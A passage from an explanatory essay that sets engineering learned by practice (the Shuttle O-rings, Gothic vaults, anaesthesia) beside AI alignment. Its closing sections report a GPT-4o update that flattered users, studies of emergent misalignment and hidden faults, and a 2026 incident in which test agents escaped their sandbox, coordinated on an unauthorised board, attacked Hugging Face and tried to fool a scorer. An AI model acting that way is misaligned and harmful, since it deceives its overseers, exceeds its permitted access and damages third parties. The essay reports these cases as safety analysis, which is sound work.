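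Feynman reported how far apart the estimates inside the programme were. The last two columns below come from the arithmetic above.

| Estimated failure rate per flight | Who held it | Chance of 24 safe flights | Safe flights needed to support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Working engineers, for the whole Shuttle | 79% | 300 |
| 1 in 300 | Marshall engineers, for the main engines | 92% | 900 |
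| 1 in 10,000 | The engine maker's engineers, for the main engines | 99.8% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA management, for both | 99.98% | 300,000 |

A record of 24 safe flights is almost as likely if the engineers are right as if the managers are, so it could not settle the argument between them. The engineers also had evidence from the Air Force officer responsible for range safety, who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid rockets, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA replied that the count covered unmanned rockets and that the chance of success for a manned vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman found it unclear whether this was an estimate or a wish. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes a former NASA head of reliability as saying that statistics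 "don't count for anything".

The Shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011 and lost two, or about 1 in 68. If management's figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

The formula also assumes that the next flight resembles the earlier ones. For a launch at 31°F, there were no comparable earlier successes to count. NASA could have pointed to the Titan, which according to one contractor's engineer had flown more than a thousand pressure joints without a failure. Even if those joints had been identical to the Shuttle's, the upper bound on the chance of failure would be 0.3 per cent per joint, or nearly 2 per cent for a Shuttle with six. That engineer thought the Shuttle's joint was more likely to fail than the Titan's.

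The definition of success also matters. Feynman found cracks in the turbine blades of the Shuttle's main engines. Civil aviation authorities count a cracked blade as a failure and certify an engine for only half the time that test engines have run without a failure. NASA came to count a blade as a failure only if it broke completely, and by that standard no engine had failed. Feynman found no such loosening of standards in the Shuttle's flight software. A separate team tested each new version as a sceptical customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as serious, even though it had harmed nobody. The team had found only about six such errors in all the programming, and he urged managers to resist suggestions to save money by cutting the testing.

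### Vaughan's account and its rivals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years on NASA's records and on interviews for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules under pressure. Engineers would find unexpected damage, analyse it, and decide through the required meetings and paperwork that the risk was acceptable. That decision then became the standard for judging the next damaged ring, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. The warnings came one at a time, among flights without damage, so no single warning seemed serious enough to ground the Shuttle. She argued that on the night before Challenger's launch, everyone shared a culture that expected numerical proof, which Thiokol's engineers did not have for their well-founded worry.

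The early years fit this account well. The NASA official who signed the 1983 waiver told the Commission that everyone considered the boosters among the least worrying parts of the Shuttle, and Thiokol's own engineers wrote many of the arguments for flying. This resembles Petroski's account of success masking error, except that NASA could see the damage on recovered parts.

Others blame the managers more directly. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission's view that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to prevent a predictable accident. Feynman put more weight on the launch schedule. He thought engineering often could not keep up, so people used apparently logical arguments to change the safety criteria and certify flights on time.

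The events of 1985 are harder to explain as gradual acceptance. In February Marshall's project review covered the effect of cold on the joints, but the one-page chart for the top-level review left out temperature. In July the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote a memo, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, to make sure that management understood how serious the erosion was. He warned that the same failure in a field joint could kill the crew. In October a colleague began a report on the team's lack of support with the word "HELP!" Several of the people who understood the seals best had not come to see the damage as normal, though those who approved flights had. On 27 January 1986 Thiokol's managers reversed their advice within 35 minutes, without any new tests. Vaughan's account explains why the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when NASA would normally have required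 proof that it was safe. Pressure from an important customer is probably a better explanation of why the managers gave way.

If a few people behaved badly, NASA could prevent a repetition by replacing them, but if Vaughan is right, conscientious successors would drift in the same way. NASA replaced most of the managers and redesigned the joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters, and the new joint never failed. But Boisjoly, in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk*, complained that neither organisation had properly re-examined its approach to risk. The Shuttle then flew 87 missions safely. On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank and struck the left wing of the *Columbia*. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, destroying the vehicle and killing its crew of seven. The tank's specifications did not allow it to shed debris that could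 hit the Shuttle, yet foam had come off on most flights, and managers had come to treat the damage as something to repair between missions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the two accidents at length and drew on Vaughan's work. The repetition under different managers is good evidence for her account, though it does not rule out pressure as an explanation, because NASA was again working to a tight schedule, this time to build the International Space Station.

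## Cathedrals and anaesthesia: practices that held up without a theory

Nearly every design described so far got into trouble, so those cases cannot show how often people manage well without a theory. Cathedrals and anaesthesia better support the view that practice can safely come before explanation. Medieval masons built stone vaults more than 40 metres high by rules of proportion, centuries before engineers had a theory of structures, and many of those vaults still stand. Doctors have given general anaesthetics since 1846 and still cannot fully explain how the drugs make people unconscious, yet very few patients now die from them.

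### Building by proportion

An arch pushes outwards as well as down, because each stone's weight wedges it against its neighbours. Masons had to make the arch thick enough to stand and the walls and buttresses deep enough to resist the push. *Galileo was Wrong* (Huerta, 2006) describes the proportions they used. One late Gothic author set the thickness of a church choir's walls at a tenth of its span and the depth of its buttresses at three-tenths. A choir 10 metres wide would have walls 1 metre thick and buttresses 3 metres deep, and a choir twice as wide would have walls and buttresses twice that size.

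Another rule needed no arithmetic. The mason divided the curve of the arch into three equal parts, drew a line from one mark down to the nearer foot of the arch, and extended it by the same length. The end of the line marked the outer face of the buttress. For a semicircular arch, this makes the buttress a quarter as deep as the span. A pointed arch pushes outwards less, and the rule gives it a slightly shallower buttress.

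Such rules were ancient. In *Why ancient cathedrals stand up*, the engineer Jacques Heyman identifies part of a builder's manual from about 600 BC in the biblical book of Ezekiel, and finds similar rules in the work of the Roman writer Vitruvius. He thinks builders found the right shapes by trial and error.

In 1638 Galileo argued that this kind of design could not work for large structures. He relied on the square-cube law, by which the stress from a structure's own weight rises in proportion to its size. The designers of the Quebec Bridge later failed to allow properly for the same effect. Galileo concluded that nobody could build palaces or temples of enormous size without changing their proportions or using stronger material. Many historians of engineering agreed and thought the masons ignorant, but they then had to explain how the masons had used these supposedly wrong rules to build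 the Pantheon in Rome and the Gothic cathedrals.

### Why shape was enough

Heyman's answer, published in 1966, starts from the low stress in the stone. Nineteenth-century engineers expressed the strength of a stone as the height of a column that would just crush its own base. This is 2 kilometres for a medium sandstone and 10 for granite. The vault at Beauvais, the tallest of any Gothic cathedral, is 48 metres high. Its piers carry the vault, the roof and the force of the wind as well as their own weight, but Heyman estimates that even the piers under a cathedral's tower are stressed to less than a tenth of the stone's crushing strength. Flying buttresses and the webs of vaults are stressed to about a hundredth.

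Crushing therefore did not threaten these buildings. Stone joints resist squeezing very well and pulling hardly at all, so an arch fails by opening at the joints and folding up. Whether it folds depends on its shape. In 1675 Robert Hooke compared an arch to a hanging chain. A chain hangs in a curve that puts every link in pure tension, and the same curve turned upside down is a path, called the line of thrust, along which an arch can carry its weight in pure compression. An arch stands if it is thick enough to contain such a line from one foot to the other. Where the line touches the edge of the stone, the joint can open like a hinge, and an arch with enough hinges collapses.

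A semicircular arch must be at least about an eighteenth as thick as its span to contain the line of thrust. Doubling every dimension makes each stone eight times as heavy, so all the forces grow eightfold but keep their directions. The line of thrust therefore passes through the corresponding points in the larger arch, and a proportion that works at 10 metres also works at 20. The stress doubles, as Galileo found, but it starts so low that this hardly matters.

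Masonry has a limiting size too, and Huerta calculates it. Each foot of the arch carries half the arch's weight. Thickening the arch adds weight and bearing area in the same proportion, so the thickness cancels out. For an arch of twice the least thickness, if the force presses on only half the width of the foot:

stress at the foot = (π × weight of a cubic metre of stone × span) / 2

With Huerta's figures for a medium sandstone, which weighs 20 kilonewtons (about 2 tonnes) per cubic metre and crushes at 20 newtons per square millimetre, the formula gives these results:

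| Span (metres) | Least thickness that can stand (metres) | Share of crushing strength used at twice that thickness |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 | 3% |
| 36 | 2 | 6% |
| 72 | 4 | 11% |
| 128 | 7 | 20% |
| 640 | 36 | 100% |

Huerta limits the allowable stress to a fifth of the crushing strength. With that limit, shape governs the design for spans up to about 128 metres, and strength governs beyond that. The Pantheon's dome spans 43 metres. The longest medieval bridge he mentions, over the Adda at Trezzo, spanned 72 metres, and no stone bridge had a longer span until after 1900.

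Like the designers in Sibly and Walker's bridge series, the masons left out a factor that grows with scale, in their case the stress in the stone. Their rule was safe because stress would have become important only at a size they never approached. Some later stone bridges came much closer to the limit. The bridge at Plauen in Germany, which spans 90 metres, has a mean stress of 6.9 newtons per square millimetre, against 1.3 in the main piers at Beauvais.

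An engineer who knew only Galileo's law could have made a masonry building more dangerous. Huerta gives the example of an arch spanning 18 metres, which needs about 1 metre of stone just to contain the line of thrust. Another 8 centimetres brings the stress within the permitted limit. An engineer who checked only stress would approve an arch of that thickness, although it is on the verge of folding up. At Palma de Mallorca, masons piled pyramids of stone on top of the cathedral's vaults. The weight presses down on the unusually slender columns and steadies them against the sideways push of the aisles. Removing the stones to reduce the stress might bring the columns down.

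Heyman's method also explains why old buildings survive so much cracking. It relies on the "safe theorem", which came from work on steel frames. If at least one pattern of internal forces balances the loads and stays inside the stone, the structure will not collapse under those loads, even if the real forces follow a different pattern. When the banks of a river give way slightly, an arch between them cracks at three joints, which act as hinges. The arch is still stable because a simple arch needs four hinges to collapse.

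The theorem applies only if the stone never crushes, the joints carry no tension and the blocks never slide. Heyman's critics have questioned how far those assumptions hold. *The Stone Skeleton*, a recent commentary that reuses the title of his 1966 article, concludes that his methods have enduring value but that engineers should use them with caution. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the new edition of his book, Heyman (2025) still holds that stability is usually the only critical requirement for masonry.

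### Beauvais, and the buildings that fell

The choir at Beauvais is the obvious test of these practices. Builders finished it in 1272, and part of the high vault fell in November 1284. Scholars have proposed at least four explanations. *Cathédrale de Beauvais* (Vernhes, Renault and Zotna, 2024) lists three. The mortar in the jointed masonry may have shrunk slowly while the slender one-piece shafts beside it did not, until the shafts broke and the flying buttresses failed. Gusts of wind may have set a buttress swaying. Or the foundations may have settled unevenly, which Heyman thought possible because his analysis found the structure sound and the ground might take about twelve years to settle. *The Collapse of the Beauvais Cathedral in 1284* (Como, 2009) investigated whether the mortar in the slender piers had crept until the piers buckled.

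Vernhes and colleagues reject the foundations as a cause. The masons who repaired the choir added a great deal of weight and left the foundations alone, so they evidently trusted them. Vernhes and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the builders decided to raise the vaults by several metres after building the lower parts for a shorter building. The raised vault pushed on its supports with more leverage than the old proportions allowed for. The repair fits this account, since the masons put new piers between the old ones, turning three wide bays into six narrow ones.

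If that is right, the collapse is evidence for proportional rules, because the masons changed the shape instead of enlarging it. But a defender of the rules could explain any collapse by saying that somebody must have departed from them. Heyman's defence of the choir is open to a similar doubt, since he calculated that it was stable and it nevertheless fell. *A Study Of Structural Behaviour Of Beauvais Cathedral* (Quintas, 1995) disputed his calculation and found that the arches crossing the choir could not carry the load of the vault.

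The second collapse is easier to explain. The cathedral's clergy chose to put a tower over the crossing, where the choir meets the transept, before building the nave. The tower, stone below and timber above, was about 150 metres high when workers finished it in 1569. Experts had examined the four piers beforehand and approved them. The choir and transept arms propped the crossing on three sides, but nothing propped it on the west, where the nave should have been. According to *Beauvais Cathedral*, the two western piers gradually tilted. Experts identified the lack of support and recommended quickly building two bays of the nave and using temporary props in the meantime. The clergy hired workers too late. The tower fell on 30 April 1573, Ascension Day, a few minutes after the procession had left the church, and injured two of the three people still inside.

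Vernhes and colleagues add that the tower and the piers beneath it weighed about 10,000 tonnes and put roughly three times today's load on the feet of the piers. The piers were tall enough that they might also have buckled. Surveyors have found parts of them up to 35 centimetres out of place at a height of 40 metres.

Beauvais is famous because so few cathedrals of its size fell down, but the surviving cathedrals alone can't show how reliable the masons' rules were. Heyman argued in his book on masonry that "the mere survival of ancient buildings implies an extreme stability of their structure". Survival is good evidence about those buildings, but a fair test of the rules would also count the churches that collapsed, including those that fell during construction and were rebuilt. According to the University of Houston, Heyman drew the upside-down chain on pictures of old arches and found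 that it fits inside all of them. If his theory is correct, an arch that could not contain the chain would have fallen long ago, so every surviving arch was bound to pass.

The calculation is the better argument for the rules because it does not depend on which buildings survived. An arch twice as thick as the minimum needed to stand has a real margin of safety, whether at 10 metres or 70.

### Anaesthesia since 1846

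General anaesthesia is a reversible, drug-induced coma in which the patient feels no pain and remembers nothing. William Morton demonstrated it with ether in 1846. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton noticed that drugs which dissolve more easily in oil are stronger anaesthetics, and proposed that the drugs act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Researchers later turned to the proteins in those membranes, especially the ion channels that control a nerve cell's electrical signals, and more recently to the circuits that connect the cells.

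Researchers still have no settled account of how general anaesthetics work. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics*, a review published since 2025, reports that it is unclear which of the drugs' molecular targets matter most. *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of General Anaesthesia Induction* finds that falling unconscious and waking up are separate processes, and that the nerve pathways involved in falling unconscious need much more study. *Perioperative Cerebral Metabolism in Patients Under General Anaesthesia With Sevoflurane or Propofol* reports great progress on the molecular details over the last two decades, but concludes that how anaesthetics cause reversible loss of consciousness "has not been well understood". Doctors meanwhile give general anaesthetics to more than 300 million patients a year, according to *Windows to Consciousness*.

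Anaesthesia took a long time to become safe. Beecher and Todd (1954), in *A study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery*, reviewed 7,977 deaths among 599,548 patients at ten American university hospitals between 1948 and 1952. They attributed one death in every 1,560 patients to anaesthesia, and calculated that in 1952 it had killed 2.4 times as many Americans as polio. Abajian, Arrowood and colleagues (1955), sixteen doctors in all, disputed the study in *Critique of "A Study of the Deaths Associated with Anesthesia and Surgery"*.

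Later figures are much lower, but they come from different kinds of count:

| Place and period | What the researchers counted | Deaths per million |
|---|---|---|
| Ten US university hospitals, 1948–1952 (Beecher and Todd) | Deaths that reviewers blamed on anaesthesia, per patient | 641 |
| Massachusetts, 1955–1964 (Zeitlin) | Deaths caused primarily by anaesthesia, per anaesthetic | 216 |
| Brazilian teaching hospital, reported in 2006 (Pignaton and colleagues) | Deaths related to anaesthesia, per anaesthetic | 112 |
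| United States, 1999–2005 | Deaths recorded under official codes for complications of anaesthesia, per surgical patient discharged | 8 |

The American figures for 1948–1952 and 1999–2005 differ by a factor of almost eighty, which probably overstates how much safer anaesthesia became. For the earlier figure, Beecher and Todd's reviewers studied each death and decided what had caused it. The later figure depends on whether a doctor mentioned anaesthesia on the death certificate, and a doctor whose patient had a weak heart might well have written only "heart failure".

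The hospital counts are more alike and suggest a roughly sixfold fall, although the hospitals were in different countries. The Massachusetts figure, which Zeitlin (1990) used as a baseline in *From the Literature*, rests on only 15 deaths. In *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality*, Pignaton, Braz and colleagues (2016) considered their own hospital's rate high. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *What is the Incidence and Common Cause of Anesthetic Death in 2014?* estimates that unexpected deaths an anaesthetist could definitely have prevented happen a handful of times per million cases. The fall is real, but nobody can reliably reduce it to a single number.

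### What made anaesthesia safer

Anaesthetists do not know exactly how their drugs cause unconsciousness, but they know a great deal about how the drugs can kill. A patient may stop breathing, develop a blocked airway or lose blood pressure, and physiologists understand all three dangers well.

Anaesthetists also don't have to predict how sensitive a particular patient will be. They give some of the drug, watch the patient's breathing, pulse and reactions, and adjust the dose. If they give too much, they can reduce the dose and breathe for the patient until the drug wears off. A bridge designer, by contrast, has to choose the thickness of a girder before any train crosses it.

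Early anaesthetists could do much less when they saw a patient in trouble. In 1848 Hannah Greener, aged 15, died under chloroform during a minor operation on her toe. The doctor could see that something was wrong but had no effective remedy. According to APSF (1999), he knew little about the drug or how to revive her, and had no expert to call on.

In the second half of the twentieth century, anaesthetists gained better instruments, and guidelines from professional bodies made continuous monitoring standard. A pulse oximeter, a clip on the finger, measures the oxygen in the blood. A capnograph measures the carbon dioxide in each breath, so it shows almost at once if a breathing tube has gone into the gullet instead of the windpipe. According to a 2014 estimate by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, airway problems were still a major cause of preventable deaths, but a much less common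 one than before. Surgery, drugs and training improved over the same period, and nobody has separated their effects from those of monitoring.

Anaesthetists also had millions of patients to learn from. Each operation was a separate trial, and a mistake usually harmed only one person. A hospital could change its practice the following week, whereas a bridge designer might have to wait years for the next bridge.

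### Halothane's rare liver injury

Halothane, which doctors first used in 1956, quickly became the most common general anaesthetic because its safety record was otherwise excellent. Reports of liver failure after operations began to appear in 1958, and by 1963 there were at least 350. According to the National Academies, a committee in 1962 found too little evidence to establish or refute a link to halothane. About 2 per cent of surgical patients died from all causes, and the committee thought that perhaps one operation in 10,000 ended in death from massive liver damage.

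The National Halothane Study then covered 856,000 operations, with data on essentially all of the 17,000 or so deaths and on a comparison sample of 38,000 operations. It led to an estimate of one fatal liver injury for roughly every 35,000 patients given halothane. An anaesthetist who gave the drug to 1,000 patients a year would have expected one such death in 35 years. By the arithmetic used earlier for the Shuttle, a hospital would need about 105,000 patients without such a death before it could rule out a risk of that size.

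Comparing overall death rates would not have exposed the problem either. Brown, Mosteller and colleagues, in *Introduction to the Study of Death Rates*, a chapter of the study's report, calculated how many patients researchers would need in order to detect a small difference between two anaesthetics:

patients needed for each drug = 72 × death rate / (difference in death rate)²

The 72 in the formula comes from requiring the true difference to be six times as large as its typical random error. With a death rate of 2 per cent, detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points takes 1.44 million patients for each drug. By the same formula, detecting halothane's one extra death in 35,000 would take about 1.8 billion patients for each drug. The two groups together would equal some 350 years of all the surgery then done in the United States. Brown and colleagues added that a real study would need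 several times more patients than the formula gives, and that small biases might hide the difference in a study of any size.

Doctors found the injury because sudden, massive liver damage is a rare cause of death after surgery. If halothane had instead killed the same number of people by slightly raising the rate of heart attacks, no one might have noticed.

Brown and colleagues pointed out that if halothane were even slightly safer overall than the alternatives, abandoning it could cause more deaths than the liver injuries did. Doctors gave it up gradually as safer drugs appeared. Some developing countries still use it because it is cheap, according to LiverTox, a US government reference on drugs and the liver.

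### Two routes to safety, and how to recognise them

Masons built safely because their rule happened to track what governs an arch's stability, its thickness relative to its span. They could apply the rule at a new size without checking as they built. Anaesthetists had no such rule for individual patients and relied on feedback that came quickly enough for them to correct mistakes.

A medieval mason could have found good evidence that his rule would hold at a larger size. Huerta's *Block models of the masonry arch and vault* explains that builders can safely scale up the behaviour of a small masonry model. A mason could have built block arches of two sizes, thinned them until they folded, and checked whether both did so at the same proportions. But a different kind of failure may appear only at a larger size, as with the columns tested only up to 7 metres, so he also needed to know how close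 his building was to crushing. He could have loaded a small block until it broke and compared that weight with the weight on an equal area of a pier. Medieval masons had no concept of stress, but this comparison needs only arithmetic.

A rule about proportions also makes it easy to tell when a design falls outside it. The rule covers a larger building of the same shape, but not a taller vault on the same piers or a tower with one side unsupported. The builders at Beauvais could have recognised both as new shapes without knowing any mechanics.

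For feedback, the question is one of time:

time from first sign to lasting harm > time to notice + time to act

When a patient stops breathing, the anaesthetist has a few minutes before lasting brain damage. A monitor sounds an alarm within a minute or so, and squeezing a bag of oxygen takes seconds. On the Millennium Bridge, the sway died away when people stopped walking. The clergy at Beauvais had months or even years of warning before the tower fell, but building two bays of the nave would have taken longer, and they hesitated. NASA had more than four years between the first burned O-ring and the loss of *Challenger*, long enough to redesign the joint, but it kept flying. Satisfying the inequality means only that someone could act in time, not that they will.

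A practitioner has to judge whether feedback is fast enough for each kind of harm separately. An anaesthetist in 1957 could have shown that it was for problems with breathing, pulse and blood pressure. But liver damage from halothane appeared days after the operation, when the patient had left the anaesthetist's care and stopping the drug could no longer help.

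## AI alignment as a working method that is not yet understood

AI developers learn much as anaesthetists do, by watching and correcting. They have no rule of proportion for predicting how the next model will treat its users, so they train it towards the conduct they want, test it, release it and fix what goes wrong. As with halothane, much depends on whether anyone notices the harm in time.

### The record in ordinary use

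The method works well enough for very wide use. In spring 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them held one conversation in a week and none of the conversations ended in some particular disaster, then by the arithmetic used for the Shuttle, the chance of that disaster in a similar conversation would be at most about 3 in 500 million. That record would be far longer than any NASA had. But the figure holds only for conversations of the same kind with the same model, and only for harm that somebody would recognise and report.

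Developers also test each model before release and publish the results in a system card. In July, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties" and was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, an earlier model that the company had rated as posing very low alignment risk. This reasoning is sensible, but it assumes that the earlier rating was right and that the two models are alike in whatever makes them behave well. Nobody can yet check the second assumption directly.

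Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that outsiders are right to be concerned that developers "do not understand how our own AI creations work" (quoted in Reece, 2025). He called this essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, but anaesthesia, used for 180 years without a full understanding of how it works, seems to be a precedent. He wanted interpretability researchers to build something like a very accurate MRI scanner for AI models. He also wrote that nobody had yet seen solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in the real world, partly because nobody could observe a model thinking about doing so.

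### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version agreed with people far too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company acknowledged possible risks to mental health and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

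OpenAI trains its models partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to answers. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a copy of the company's first statement on its developer forum, attributes the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little thought for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. People often like being flattered, so the ratings that should have exposed the fault probably rewarded it.

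This was a failure by the standard applied to the bridges, because OpenAI had released a model that behaved in a way the company did not intend. It was easy to reverse because the company still had the earlier version. OpenAI said it would change the model's training and standing instructions and add safeguards for honesty. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, found OpenAI's first statement short on detail but compared the second to a good post-mortem of a computer outage.

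Willison also mentions that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had gone through five major updates since its launch. The relevant trials for predicting whether the next update will work well are past updates, because each one changes the model that everybody uses. Five good updates in a row would rule out only a failure rate above 45 per cent per update, however many conversations each had handled.

### Narrow training, broad misconduct

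The other surprise of 2025 came when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security hole. As expected, the model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these answers, including telling users to electrocute themselves and calling for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

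*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes controls in which training on secure code, or on insecure code that the examples presented as educational, did not produce the effect. The flawed code alone did not explain the result. It seemed to matter that the assistant in the examples gave the code to someone who had not asked for flawed code.

Researchers usually measure the effect by asking the fine-tuned model a set of open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another AI model then scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They discard answers that score 50 or less for coherence and calculate:

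misalignment rate = answers scoring below 30 for alignment / all coherent answers

Rates of emergent misalignment vary greatly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives figures for insecure code, and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives figures for three kinds of bad advice. *Position* (2026), a critique of this research, used harmless examples in which the assistant expresses aesthetic preferences.

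| Narrow training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None (the original model in the insecure-code study) | 0% |
| Insecure code, six runs | 1.8–5.3% |
| Harmless aesthetic preferences | 5.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 26.8% |
| Bad sports advice | 27.3% |
| Risky financial advice | 34.5% |

The studies used different questions and set-ups, so the table does not rank the data by how dangerous they are. For four of the six insecure-code runs, the uncertainty range includes zero. Domingues and colleagues warn that the rate depends heavily on the questions, the scoring model and the cut-off scores.

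The result for aesthetic preferences is higher than the 4 per cent that an earlier study reported for misaligned code, so some of what researchers call emergent misalignment may be general damage from fine-tuning. Nearly a quarter of that model's answers were too incoherent to count, which also suggests general damage.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly available models on thirteen datasets and tested them on 3,202 questions covering eight kinds of misconduct, leaving out questions from the same subject as the training. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so bad answers in the training data have an effect of their own. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could still misbehave in quite different ways, so a single percentage describes the problem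 badly.

### What interpretability has explained

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o, which they could fully access because they worked at OpenAI. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a program that splits the activity in one layer of a model into separate features, in this case 2.1 million. They compared each feature's activity before and after the harmful training, picked out a thousand whose activity had risen, and turned these up or down to see what the model did.

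Ten features had the strongest control over the misconduct. Turning up the most powerful, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers. Turning it down in the misaligned versions made such answers rarer. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on, and that training it to give bad answers strengthens the malicious ones. After such training, some reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, referred to a "bad boy persona".

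Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. They searched a million web documents for the features' likely source and found stories about villains and domination. By strengthening single features, they made as many as 62 per cent of a model's answers misaligned.

Loss of safety training can't fully explain why fine-tuning makes a model misaligned, at least when the fine-tuning is on bad advice. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It gave few malicious answers at first, but after fine-tuning on bad advice it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did.

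Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. They recorded the internal activity that each test question produced in the original model, before any harmful training, and measured how far it lay from the average activity for the training questions:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is close to 1 when two patterns of activity point in nearly the same direction. After training, the questions nearest the training data drew the most malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across twelve combinations of model and data. When the researchers instructed a model to play an evil character instead of training it, distance made no difference. They argue that if harmful training worked by switching the model to another character, its effect should not fade with distance either. A defender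 of the persona account could reply that training may strengthen a character more in some settings than in others.

Li and colleagues also found that misalignment depended on the format of the training data as well as its content. Changing the format, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as programming exercises, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. They then took a pattern of activity associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, which increased misalignment. An engineer who relied on removing that pattern as a general fix would have made the second model worse.

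Li and colleagues' distance measure comes closest in this research to knowledge of limits, because it predicts where misconduct will appear. It still falls far short of the Reynolds number. They averaged the questions in small groups and reported the best-performing layer of each model. Both choices make the correlation look stronger, although many other layers gave similar results. The measure also predicts which questions will draw bad answers once someone has trained a model on harmful data, but it does not identify harmful data that nobody suspects.

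Repairing a misaligned model raises a similar problem, because the repair can work for a reason nobody intended. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model with about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports equally quick repairs in other models, but traces much of the success to the length of the answers in its data. Once the lengths were evened out, the models could be pushed into misalignment and back again repeatedly. This does not refute Wang and colleagues' result. Domingues and colleagues cite a study in which some remedies only hid the fault, so that the models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a particular cue appeared.

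Emergent misalignment was a warning sign that researchers found in experimental models and could study before it hurt anyone. They handled it well in that many groups reproduced it, argued over it and looked for remedies. Wang and colleagues proposed using the persona feature as an alarm during training, because it sometimes revealed misalignment before their ordinary tests did. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) adds that the effect gives malicious people an easy way to corrupt a model. But after more than a year of work, researchers still don't agree on the cause. Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation rests on different models, data and code, so nobody can yet test one against another.

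### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The models ran as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. OpenAI had relaxed the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, but meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, broke into OpenAI's own research systems and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

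METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own programs on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

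The attack came late in a series of events that had begun two months earlier, and the agents then broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file | Training continued |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not learn how significant this was |
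| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff decided that the tests need not stop |
| 4–8 July | Heavy activity by agents caused an outage of a shared service | Rebuilt the service, closed one known weakness and resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board | Did not connect this with the earlier signs |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
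| 19–21 July | A security alert exposed agents in OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the tests, traced the link to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

Agents entered another company's systems and took private data, which is a failure, though OpenAI calls the whole incident a "warning shot". The warning signs were the events of May and June. The first unauthorised internet access came more than six weeks before the attack, which was ample time to act. As with the Shuttle's O-rings, some people saw the odd behaviour, but this did not change the decision to carry on.

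METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automatic scorer worked. They had been stuck on test problems, some of which METR describes as impossible because of faults in the test. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and that 93 per cent of the problems discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers dishonestly. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing, not even a higher score.

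Training had probably contributed. OpenAI found that during one training run the agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment, and that some were rewarded for cheating. One copied the original version of a program it was supposed to recreate and received a high score. A year earlier, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had found that training a model to cheat on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight, though it did not make the model broadly malicious. So OpenAI had some knowledge of the mechanism but did not prevent it from operating.
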